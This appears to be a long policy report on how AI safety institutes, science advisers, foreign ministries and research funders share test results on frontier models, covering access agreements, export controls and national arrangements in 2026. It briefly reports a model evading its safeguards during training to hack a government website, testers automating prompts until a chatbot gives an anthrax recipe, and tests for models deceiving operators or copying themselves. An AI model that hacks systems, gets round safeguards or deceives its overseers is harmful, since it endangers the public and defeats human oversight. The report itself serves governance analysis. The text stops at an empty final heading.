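# How science advisers, foreign ministries, AI safety institutes and research funders share information about frontier AI models

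## The four kinds of body and what each needs to know

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build these models and know far more about them than any government does. Governments try to learn more through four kinds of public body. AI safety institutes test the models, science advisers brief ministers, foreign ministries deal with other states, and research funders pay outside scientists to study what nobody yet understands. What one of these bodies learns is often useful to the other three and to their counterparts abroad, but they answer to different people, work to different deadlines and do not all want the same facts.

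In September 2026, an OpenAI model got round its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Because OpenAI is an American company, testers in both the United States and Australia would want to know how the model did it. Ministers would want to know whether it could happen again, and diplomats would want to know what explanation one government owed the other.

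### Models and tests

"General-purpose" means that the same model can write software and answer questions about chemistry. "Frontier" is relative, and the models it describes change quickly. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open ones, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. On cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A warning about what a closed model can do may therefore apply to an open model half a year later.

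An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. To measure a capability, testers set a task and count how often the model completes it. One of UK AISI's tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. To test safeguards, testers try to get a model to produce material that its developer built it to refuse. In a New York Times profile of UK AISI that The Indian Express republished, four testers ask a chatbot how to make anthrax, get refusals, and then send it thousands of automated prompts until it produces a recipe.

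Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases a model, while the company can still repair a safeguard or hold the model back. UK AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that evaluations may miss the upper limit of what a model can do and may fail to establish that its safeguards work ("Safety" became "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025). UK AISI therefore does not declare any model "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. A clean result means only that these testers did not find a problem in the time they had, which people who receive the result second-hand easily forget.

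### Whom the four bodies answer to, and what they want

In this report, an institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. UK AISI is not a regulator. It sits inside the science department, so it answers to the science secretary and, through the minister, to Parliament. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first tests were to cover help for malicious actors, societal harms such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and signs that a model could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

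The founding paper gave UK AISI the jobs of testing, research, and passing information to policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. The channels for sharing information are voluntary. UK AISI shares test results with other countries where a model will be used, but only when it can do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which leaves nearly everything to judgement.

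Ministers have also described the audience for UK AISI's work in different ways. In 2023 they said it was for the world. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, promised to share the research with "our allies" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). None of these statements commits UK AISI to sharing any particular result, and according to The Indian Express, it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

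A science adviser is an official or unit that gives ministers scientific evidence, either for the whole government or inside one ministry. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) does this for the US president. Congress normally funds OSTP through a single account, without fixing sums for particular activities, and limits the number of staff the money may support (House Science Committee, 2026). An office funded this way can turn to a new subject quickly, but it has no laboratory and must get test results from others. It mostly needs to know what is likely to happen because a model exists, how sure the scientists are, and what the government could do about it in the time available.

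A foreign ministry needs to know less about the model and more about who else has information about it. In autumn 2026 the US State Department ordered American diplomats to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in all official correspondence, according to Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026). The order is a small matter and the source is a motoring website, but the example illustrates how much of a diplomat's work is choosing words. A test result sent abroad through an embassy may arrive worded differently from the original. In return, a foreign ministry offers a channel to governments that have no AI safety institute, and a place in forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

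A research funder is a public agency, charity or joint fund that pays for research by others, and it works on a much longer timescale than the other bodies. UK Research and Innovation, the United Kingdom's main public funder, is putting up to £60 million into two AI labs, including £2 million per lab for at least ten doctoral students. A doctorate takes three or four years, and by then today's frontier models will be several generations old. A funder therefore gains little from hearing that one model failed one test, and more from hearing which problems keep coming back and which of those nobody knows how to measure.

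The four kinds of body overlap. UK AISI has more than £15 million of its own to give in grants, and it backs the Alignment Project, a joint fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended behaviour. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told Greenberg that the fund offers computing power and collaboration across disciplines as well as money. Some people also hold roles in more than one body. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

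In the table, UK AISI's column follows its founding paper, except for the entries on speed and risk. Those entries, and most of the other three columns, are inferences from the ordinary work of such bodies. The other three kinds of body were not created with frontier models in mind.

| | Institute (UK AISI) | Science adviser (OSTP) | Foreign ministry (US State Department) | Research funder (UKRI) |
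|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to | The science secretary and, through the minister, Parliament | The president; Congress sets its budget | The secretary of state and the president | The science department; expert reviewers judge the projects |
| Must act within | Days or weeks, ideally before release | Hours or days of a minister's question | Hours in an emergency, months in a negotiation | Months or years |
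| Wants to know | What the model can do and whether its safeguards hold | What this means for the country, how sure the testers are, what ministers could do | Which governments know already, which are exposed, what it may tell them | Which problems nobody can yet measure or fix |
| Can offer the others | Test results, methods, staff who know the models | A hearing with ministers, and an account they can follow | A channel to other states, and a sense of how they will react | Money, computing power, outside researchers |
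| Risks by sharing | The developer's goodwill; giving attackers a method | Ministers' trust, if advice leaks or turns out wrong | An ally's confidence; its own negotiating position | Applicants' unpublished ideas; its name for independence |

The developer's goodwill probably matters most. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, which is central to the case for widening its work in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). If a company's test results appear in a newspaper, it can decline the next test, and then the science adviser, the foreign ministry and the funder have nothing to share.

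### How unequal the sources are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart are the institutes other governments are most likely to hear from, but they differ greatly in size. By its own figures, the UK institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the UK government announced a further £120 million. AFP's report does not include the number of years this money covers, so it cannot simply be added to the annual figure.

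The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed from the US AI Safety Institute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $1.85 billion that year, including $55 million for AI, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). US CAISI therefore received about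 half of one per cent of NIST's budget.

Published estimates of the ratio differ. The Associated Press puts US CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. At the exchange rate in the New York Times profile, £66 million is about $88 million, or nearly nine times $10 million. The ratio depends on the year and the currency, but the gap is large on all of these figures.

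The gap may narrow. NIST (2026) has asked to raise US CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks US CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who directs OSTP, also supported more money for the body that supplies the evidence. He told Obernolte at a hearing in July 2026 that US CAISI could certainly use more, chiefly to recruit people whom companies would pay far better. In November the Associated Press was still reporting a budget of $10 million.

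In November 2026, US CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. According to Transformer, the administration halted its model assessment reports in June. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by US CAISI. This is only suggestive, because companies choose what goes into those documents and US CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that the testing continues, and the staff have a strong reputation in Washington.

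The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has the smaller of the two public testers, and most other governments have less than either. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and the International Network links several of them. Yet when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and kept it from the public, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to the New York Times. It released findings six days later. Until then, any other foreign government that wanted an independent view of Mythos could ask only UK AISI. Companies do not tell even UK AISI's researchers how they train and build the leading models.

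### A model three weeks from release

An American company might give an institute in an allied country early access to a new model three weeks before release. The institute would have only those three weeks with the model, while the company may already have been using it for months. UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before the public sees them, so governments learn late what the models can do. Inc. Russia (2026) summarizes the letter's argument.

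On the first day, the testers have the model attempt a long attack on a simulated company network ten times, and it succeeds twice. They want a copy of the model with its safeguards switched off, to see its underlying ability, and an assurance that they are testing the version that will go on sale. Above all, they want more runs. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence interval. Twenty successes in a hundred would narrow the range to between 13 and 29 per cent. If the team can run and check ten attempts each working day, a hundred attempts take two weeks, which leaves the company five working days to change anything.

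The science adviser cannot wait for that. A minister wants to know this week whether hospitals and banks should act, and "somewhere between 3 and 56 per cent" is hard to present to a cabinet. If the adviser drops the range and reports one run in five, they may look foolish when the better figure arrives. But waiting for the hundredth run would use up most of the warning time. It seems better to send the first result at once with its range, and to say which day the next one will come.

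Ministers can handle more uncertainty than their officials sometimes assume. In the letter of November 2026, UK AISI's directors told Burnham that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he read the sentence to a parliamentary committee, including the caveat.

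The foreign ministry will first ask whether the US government knows. The company is American but has customers around the world, and other friendly governments would want to know before release day that their networks may be at risk. The US government may want to finish its own review before anyone else spreads the news. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a precedent from press reports: in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had completed their reviews, and UK AISI regained access after 17 days. An interruption of that length would leave the institute in the invented case four days.

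Diplomats in this position have good reason to soften the message, because a blunt note to ten governments that names the company could annoy the ally and lose the institute its access to the next model. They might propose describing the danger without the name, but a bank's security team can do little with a warning about an unnamed model on an unstated date, and if the note gives the date, everyone will guess the name. The institute may also have promised the company to say nothing before release. Someone has to decide which of these drawbacks to accept, and the test results do not determine that choice.

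The research funder asks for the most information. It wants university groups to see the task, the prompts and the full record of each run, and to be free to publish, because other scientists cannot check a result or build on it without the method. In this case, the method includes a working way to bypass the model's safeguards. Publishing it before the company has fixed the safeguards would give attackers the bypass, and the company also has commercial reasons to keep it secret.

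Delaying publication solves part of this problem. UK AISI already tells companies about the safeguard failures it finds so that they can fix them, and a paper that appears after the repair does much less harm. Delay helps less when a paper describes a capability. The company can tighten the safeguards around a model's skill at attacking networks, but the model keeps the skill, so a description of how to bring it out stays sensitive for as long as the model is in use. Secrecy also helps only for a short time. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, anyone will be able to download a comparable model within the year and remove its safeguards. If a funder waits until then to describe the problem in its call for proposals, the research will start after that model is available.

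## Dividing the work inside one government

How soon a diplomat hears about a test result depends partly on which department employs the testers. The result in the invented case, two successes in ten attacks on a simulated company network, would reach the foreign ministry by a different route in each of London, Washington, Paris, Tokyo and Ottawa. Official documents and press reports describe parts of these routes. The other steps, usually including the last one into the foreign ministry, are inferences from what the offices normally do.

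### The United Kingdom

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed UK AISI. UK AISI and responsibility for AI strategy move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments on the prime minister's behalf (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

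Until July, the science secretary was responsible for both the institute and the main public research funder. That post no longer exists, and two departments now share those responsibilities. Research funding went to the business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The minister closest to the institute's work is Kanishka Narayan, the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He is the most visible link between the two departments because he holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports.

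The position of science advice is less clear. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, had been attached to DSIT, but the Cabinet Office's account of the changes does not mention it. The Foreign Office has its own chief scientific adviser.

The best documented step in the British route is from the testers to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, so a finding could reach Downing Street without passing between offices. Such a link is very fast, but it depends on one person staying in post. Leung then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. Her new roles still connect the institute with the Taskforce, but the Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister only "in due course".

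How the result gets from there to the Foreign Office has to be inferred. The chief scientific adviser is the obvious recipient, and could explain to the officials responsible for particular countries what two successes in ten attempts means. But the Cabinet Office also deals with foreign partners itself. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office and Narayan, rather than the Foreign Office, published the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. In it, the two governments promised to share information better, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies work closely together. A sensitive British result would therefore probably reach Ottawa through intelligence staff, and British diplomats there might see it only if someone copied them in.

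### The United States

US CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. Some other agencies can learn of its results early because their staff help produce them. When US CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said evaluators from across government may join its tests. These evaluators also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that US CAISI convenes on national security. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

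A month later President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking skills. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified set of tests. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science adviser and others. The three lead agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST, among others, about the process.

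The order does not mention the State Department, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies" that the lead agencies involve "as appropriate". The documented route for a cyber finding therefore reaches the science adviser but not the diplomats. State may have a role in the detailed testing framework, which the White House finished in August but had still not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

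In October Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces his full statement, which puts the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office in charge. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. They are to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, a list that does not include foreign governments.

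Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names more of the Force's participants, based on press accounts of its charter. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, takes part from outside. The list includes no serving diplomat, though it may be incomplete. The Force is relying on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, led by David Sacks, for a study of AI's risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

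Most of the public record on the State Department's part concerns vocabulary. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles. Foreign partners may have to learn new titles for the officials they deal with.

US CAISI, meanwhile, meets foreign testers itself. Under its old name, it founded the International Network in 2024, and it hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, which is diplomatic work. All five governments compared here belong to the network. The document the network published in February 2026 covers methods, not results for particular models.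 But people who have spent days debating methods know whom to call when they find something, so the quickest way for American test results to reach a foreign government may bypass the State Department.

### France, Japan and Canada

In early 2025, France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, by linking existing bodies rather than creating a new agency. These bodies include the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry. The secretariat also prepares the meetings of the president's defence council, where the foreign minister has a seat. Because the secretariat helps steer INESIA, a serious result could go to it from the testers. The result might then reach the foreign minister through the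 council, though this second step is an inference, and a result that did not merit the president's attention would need another route. The secretariat also oversees the rules for protecting national secrets, so it could both judge a finding and decide which French officials may read it.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. A committee of several ministries, which has included the foreign ministry from the start, oversees the institute. This is the most direct formal link between testers and diplomats in any of the five countries, but it doesn't give the foreign ministry a right to see particular results.

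A result that reached the ministry would enter an established system of scientific advice. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Science and Technology* traces this system to 2015, when the foreign minister got a first science and technology adviser. Oki Taikan, a hydrologist at the University of Tokyo, has held the post since April 2026. The adviser recommendations that the ministry lists cover Africa, the Arctic, the UN's development goals and Japan's research base, and none has AI in its title. So the adviser would probably have to ask the institute what a result meant. The ministry has other people working on AI, since it sent a parliamentary vice-minister to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

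Canada's institute is in the industry department. CIFAR, a research charity, runs the part of the institute's research that academics propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Of the five arrangements, this one ties testing most closely to research funding, so a problem that the institute cannot solve should reach university scientists quickly. The institute's route to the foreign ministry is harder to see, and much of the visible diplomacy goes through politicians instead. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called a meeting of like-minded ministers in September 2026. Three days later at the UN, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models. Canada's diplomats presumably helped with both, but the British and Canadian announcement that records these events credits only the ministers.

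| | Where the testers sit | Steps on record | Steps inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, under the July 2026 changes | One person linked UK AISI to the prime minister until September 2026; the Cabinet Office announces partnerships abroad | Cabinet Office to Foreign Office |
| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Evaluators from other agencies may join tests; the NSA consults the science adviser on which models to cover | Any step to the State Department |
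| France | Existing public bodies | The defence and security secretariat steers their work with the economy ministry | Secretariat to foreign ministry |
| Japan | A public agency under the economy ministry | The foreign ministry has a seat on the committee that oversees the institute | Which results the committee sees; committee to embassies |
| Canada | Industry department | The AI minister deals with foreign ministers directly | Industry department to foreign ministry |

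### Where the institute sits

Moving testers to the centre of government gets them attention. The prime minister's staff can tell other departments to act, and they already bring diplomats, intelligence officers and scientists into the same meetings. But the move is disruptive and expensive. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the end of DSIT "a big mistake". Raconteur also cites an estimate from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million at the outset and far more in lost productivity. It cites industry estimates that the upheaval could take six months.

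However, these were forecasts from the new government's first days, and several came from people who had built or depended on the old arrangement. In October the government announced extra money for UK AISI, which suggests that the institute has not suffered from being nearer to the prime minister. But its new position does make it more dependent on his interest in the subject, which a successor may not share.

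A science, industry or commerce department is closer to the companies and to university researchers. Developers may also be more willing to give an unreleased model to a standards body than to an intelligence agency. But such a department lacks rank. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the United States and gave up Anthropic equity to direct US CAISI, and was out after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. US CAISI also still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026. A foreign institute that builds a relationship with its director may have to start again with someone else a few months later.

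Security bodies have vetted staff, protected computers and long practice in exchanging secrets with allies, but few people can use what these bodies find. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that many of the security professionals who protect American infrastructure will not learn the results, and that developers' own staff may not either if they lack clearance. The order also does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Many diplomats and nearly all of a research funder's outside reviewers would not see the results either.

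Oversight by several ministries, as in Japan, involves diplomats from the beginning, but it also gives each ministry a chance to object before a result is shared. Because committees meet on fixed dates and developers release models on their own schedules, the arrangement works better if members agree beforehand who may forward an urgent finding between meetings.

A standing duty to brief the foreign ministry probably does more to keep diplomats informed than the choice of which department houses the institute. UK AISI could have briefed the Foreign Office every week when it was in DSIT, and its move to the Cabinet Office doesn't ensure that it will.

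### One contact for foreign partners

A foreign institute with a question about an American model could reasonably contact any of several US bodies. US CAISI is the main contact for companies that want to test commercial AI systems with the US government. Under the June order, companies can also approach the government through a process that the NSA and its partners run. The Super Intelligence Force then took on coordinating the government's overall dealings with AI companies. None of the three announcements names a contact for other governments. A British official would probably start with US CAISI out of habit, and might not learn that another body was making the decision.

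The Justice Department has solved a smaller version of this problem. In October 2026 it set up its own AI task force, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. One of the task force's jobs is to be the department's "principal point of contact" with the Super Intelligence Force and, where appropriate, with other departments. It can also ask prosecutors to tell it when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges. That power makes the contact role useful, because otherwise the task force could pass on only what it happened to hear. A foreign ministry or an institute could copy both the contact role and the power to ask for information.

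With a single contact, partners get one answer and the government keeps one record of what it has told them. But the contact can become a bottleneck, and a generalist will give vague replies to technical questions. It seems sensible to let testers talk directly to each other about methods, and to send anything that amounts to a government's position through one named office. That office needs a deputy, because frontier models are also released during the summer holidays.

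Without such a rule, two departments can give an ally different answers even when they agree. Suppose the institute tells its counterpart on Monday that the model succeeded in two of ten attempts. By Friday the testers have finished forty more, with four successes, and the embassy passes on the new total of six successes in fifty attempts. The ally now has one message with a success rate of 20 per cent and another with 12 per cent, and may suspect that somebody is playing down the danger. If every message includes the date and the number of attempts, and the contact office keeps a list of what went to whom, the office can clear up the confusion with one phone call.

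Real disagreement within a government is harder to repair. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, even though US CAISI and UK AISI belonged to the same network for cooperation on testing. If British officials had asked the Commerce Department that month how cooperation was going, they could have received an honest, friendly answer that left out the White House's request. A contact office can prevent this only if it has the authority to get answers from every part of its own government, including the most senior.

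### Liaison officers, secondments and clearances

Written handovers lose information, so governments also move staff between bodies. An official on secondment works temporarily for another body. A liaison officer keeps working for the home body but spends much of the week with the other one. A diplomat on secondment to an institute would learn how much can be concluded from ten test attempts. A tester at the foreign ministry could answer an ally's technical question during the meeting instead of a week later.

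The public record has only partial examples. The evaluators from other agencies who join US CAISI's tests come close, because they go home knowing how the testers reached a result. Leung's double role in London did the same work at a much higher level. Japan's foreign ministry plans to post science and technology fellows to its embassies, which would put someone who understands a finding in the same city as the government that needs to hear it. (Exchanges of staff between countries raise separate questions about secrets.)

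The burden of staff exchanges falls mostly on the institutes. Losing even one tester would noticeably affect a small body such as US CAISI. Hosting a diplomat is easier for an institute than lending a tester, and a few months would probably teach the diplomat enough. The foreign ministry then has to give that person a job that uses the knowledge, which ministries that rotate their staff every few years do not always do well.

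None of these people can do the work without a security clearance, which is a government's judgement, after background checks, that a person may see secret material. Higher-level clearances often take months, by which time a result about a model three weeks from release would be out of date. A foreign ministry therefore has to choose and clear its AI contacts before there is anything to tell them. The contacts also need a secure room and a computer on the right network to receive secret documents.

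In the United Kingdom, the office that carries out security vetting is moving to a new agency within the Cabinet Office's group of bodies. This will put UK AISI and its vetters in the same group, but the agency operates at arm's length and may not clear people any faster.

Giving everyone a security clearance would also be a mistake. Institutes recruit internationally, and some of their best researchers may be foreign citizens who cannot get higher-level clearances. University scientists on public grants seldom have any clearance. If an institute does all its work at the secret level, it loses these people, and the diplomats who receive its findings may not share them with the governments they hoped to warn. A more workable division keeps most testing unclassified, restricts the few results that would help an attacker, and ensures that at least two people in each of the four bodies can read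 those results.

### When the foreign ministry finds out from the news

If an institute publishes a result as quickly as UK AISI did on Mythos and does not warn the foreign ministry, an ambassador may first hear of it from the host government, which has read about it in the press. The host government will ask why it was not told, and the ambassador will have to find out. Each occasion does little harm, but over time the host government learns not to rely on the embassy for this information.

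The institute can prevent this with little effort by sending the foreign ministry its publication dates and a short note on each finding a day or two ahead, and by treating the note as part of publishing. The note also gives diplomats a chance to object, so the two sides have reason to agree in advance that the ministry may ask for a delay of fixed length but may not change the finding.

Nobody knows in advance when a leak will come. Much of what is public about the Super Intelligence Force's charter comes from press reports, so embassies in Washington without a good contact were reading about their new counterpart in the newspapers. When a story leaks, the foreign ministry needs the name of someone at the institute who will confirm or correct it within the hour and is allowed to do so without asking a minister first.

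## Obtaining access to a model

An institute normally gets an unreleased model by asking the company that built it. UK AISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Companies enter these agreements voluntarily. In 2026 UK AISI tested several of the strongest American models before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. That September, it reportedly had to wait for the US government as well as the companies.

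### What an access agreement covers

The simplest form of access is an account. Testers send prompts to the model over the internet, as a customer would, and the model stays on the company's computers. This shows them how the product will behave in public. But if the model refuses to write an attack program, they do not learn whether it could have written one. To find out, they need the developer to switch off the filters around the model or supply a version not trained to refuse.

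That version is more dangerous than the product, so the developer will want to set conditions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting the experts, giving them versions with and without guardrails, and controlling the environment they work in. Developers have even stronger reasons to keep the weights to themselves, because anyone who copies them has the model permanently.

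Testers also need technical documents that describe which safeguards are active in their copy, what the developer's own tests found, and what scaffolding the developer used. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Two teams can give the same model the same task and get different success rates because one team built better scaffolding. An institute that does not know about the developer's scaffolding may report that a model is weaker than it is.

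The agreement should specify when access begins and whether it continues after release, because developers keep changing safeguards up to the launch and beyond. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) raises this problem in discussing OpenAI's updates to the model's safeguards. The updated safeguards may well have been sound, but Transformer argues that testing achieves little if outside testers cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company need not listen to them. An institute can make verification easier by asking for a few days with the final version, even if it has already spent weeks on an earlier one.

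In return, the developer may ask the institute not to disclose the model's existence and release date, its training methods, or any method of bypassing its safeguards that still works. The developer may also want to read a report before publication. It seems reasonable to let the company correct errors and remove trade secrets, but the report would be useless to everyone else if the company could alter the conclusions.

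The institute also has confidential material to protect. If it sends questions about biological weapons to a company's computers, the company can read them, and some of the questions may draw on restricted knowledge. A developer that has seen a test can also train its next model to pass it, deliberately or not. Engineers have tried to solve both problems with systems that hide each side's material from the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a demonstration that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. The secure computation took just over a minute, but it used GPT-2, a model from 2019, in place of a frontier model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the confidential test. A later collaboration used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and published its method but no score. Google DeepMind's staff wrote that Google could not see the prompts,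 and that this would matter most for cyber tests and for tests by governments. Neither exercise shows how the method would perform when a frontier model attempts a task that takes hours.

An institute can put all of this in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that states intentions and normally has no legal force. Since September 2026, an institute outside the United States has had reason to add a term on what the company will do if its own government tells it to delay access. The company could not promise to defy an order, but it could promise to tell the institute the same day, so that the testers know why their account is late.

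### Export controls and "trusted partners"

In April 2026, UK AISI was reportedly the only non-US government body to test Claude Mythos Preview. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, said afterwards that many other countries wanted to learn from its work. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament in May that UK AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

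In June UK AISI tested two more Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the version for general use), before their launch. The minister confirmed the tests in a House of Lords debate on 16 June, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A peer said UK AISI had found ways round the guardrails, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model regardless. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, but said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on precautions. Early access gave the government time to prepare, though it had no power to delay the launch.

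By the time of that debate, nobody could use either model. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order was an export control, a legal restriction on passing technology to foreigners, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI reports that the company shut out all its customers because it could not easily comply any other way. The order's wording also covered British government testers.

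Lutnick's letter cited technologies essential to national security, and RUSI also mentions a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). Anthropic said it did not believe the restrictions were warranted, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). In the Lords, one peer complained that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to act, while another defended the US government, saying it had used the laws it had to respond urgently to a security flaw. The minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government.

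The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. President Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the order prompted the leaders to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme, under which selected countries or companies outside the United States could use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. RUSI, however, reports that the European leaders and the companies did not discuss the order itself, and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

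President Trump's executive order of 2 June uses "trusted partners" in a narrower sense. Under the order, developers of the most capable models work with the US government to choose partners who get a model before the public does, to protect critical infrastructure, according to California Insider. In both senses, partners get the model to defend their own systems. A foreign bank on such a list could use it to look for security flaws in its own network. An institute needs different terms to test a model properly, such as reduced safeguards and permission to report what it finds, and a place on the list would not necessarily provide them.

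*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that by July the White House was deciding who could use restricted models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen the members of these programmes themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said that participation was voluntary.

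### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

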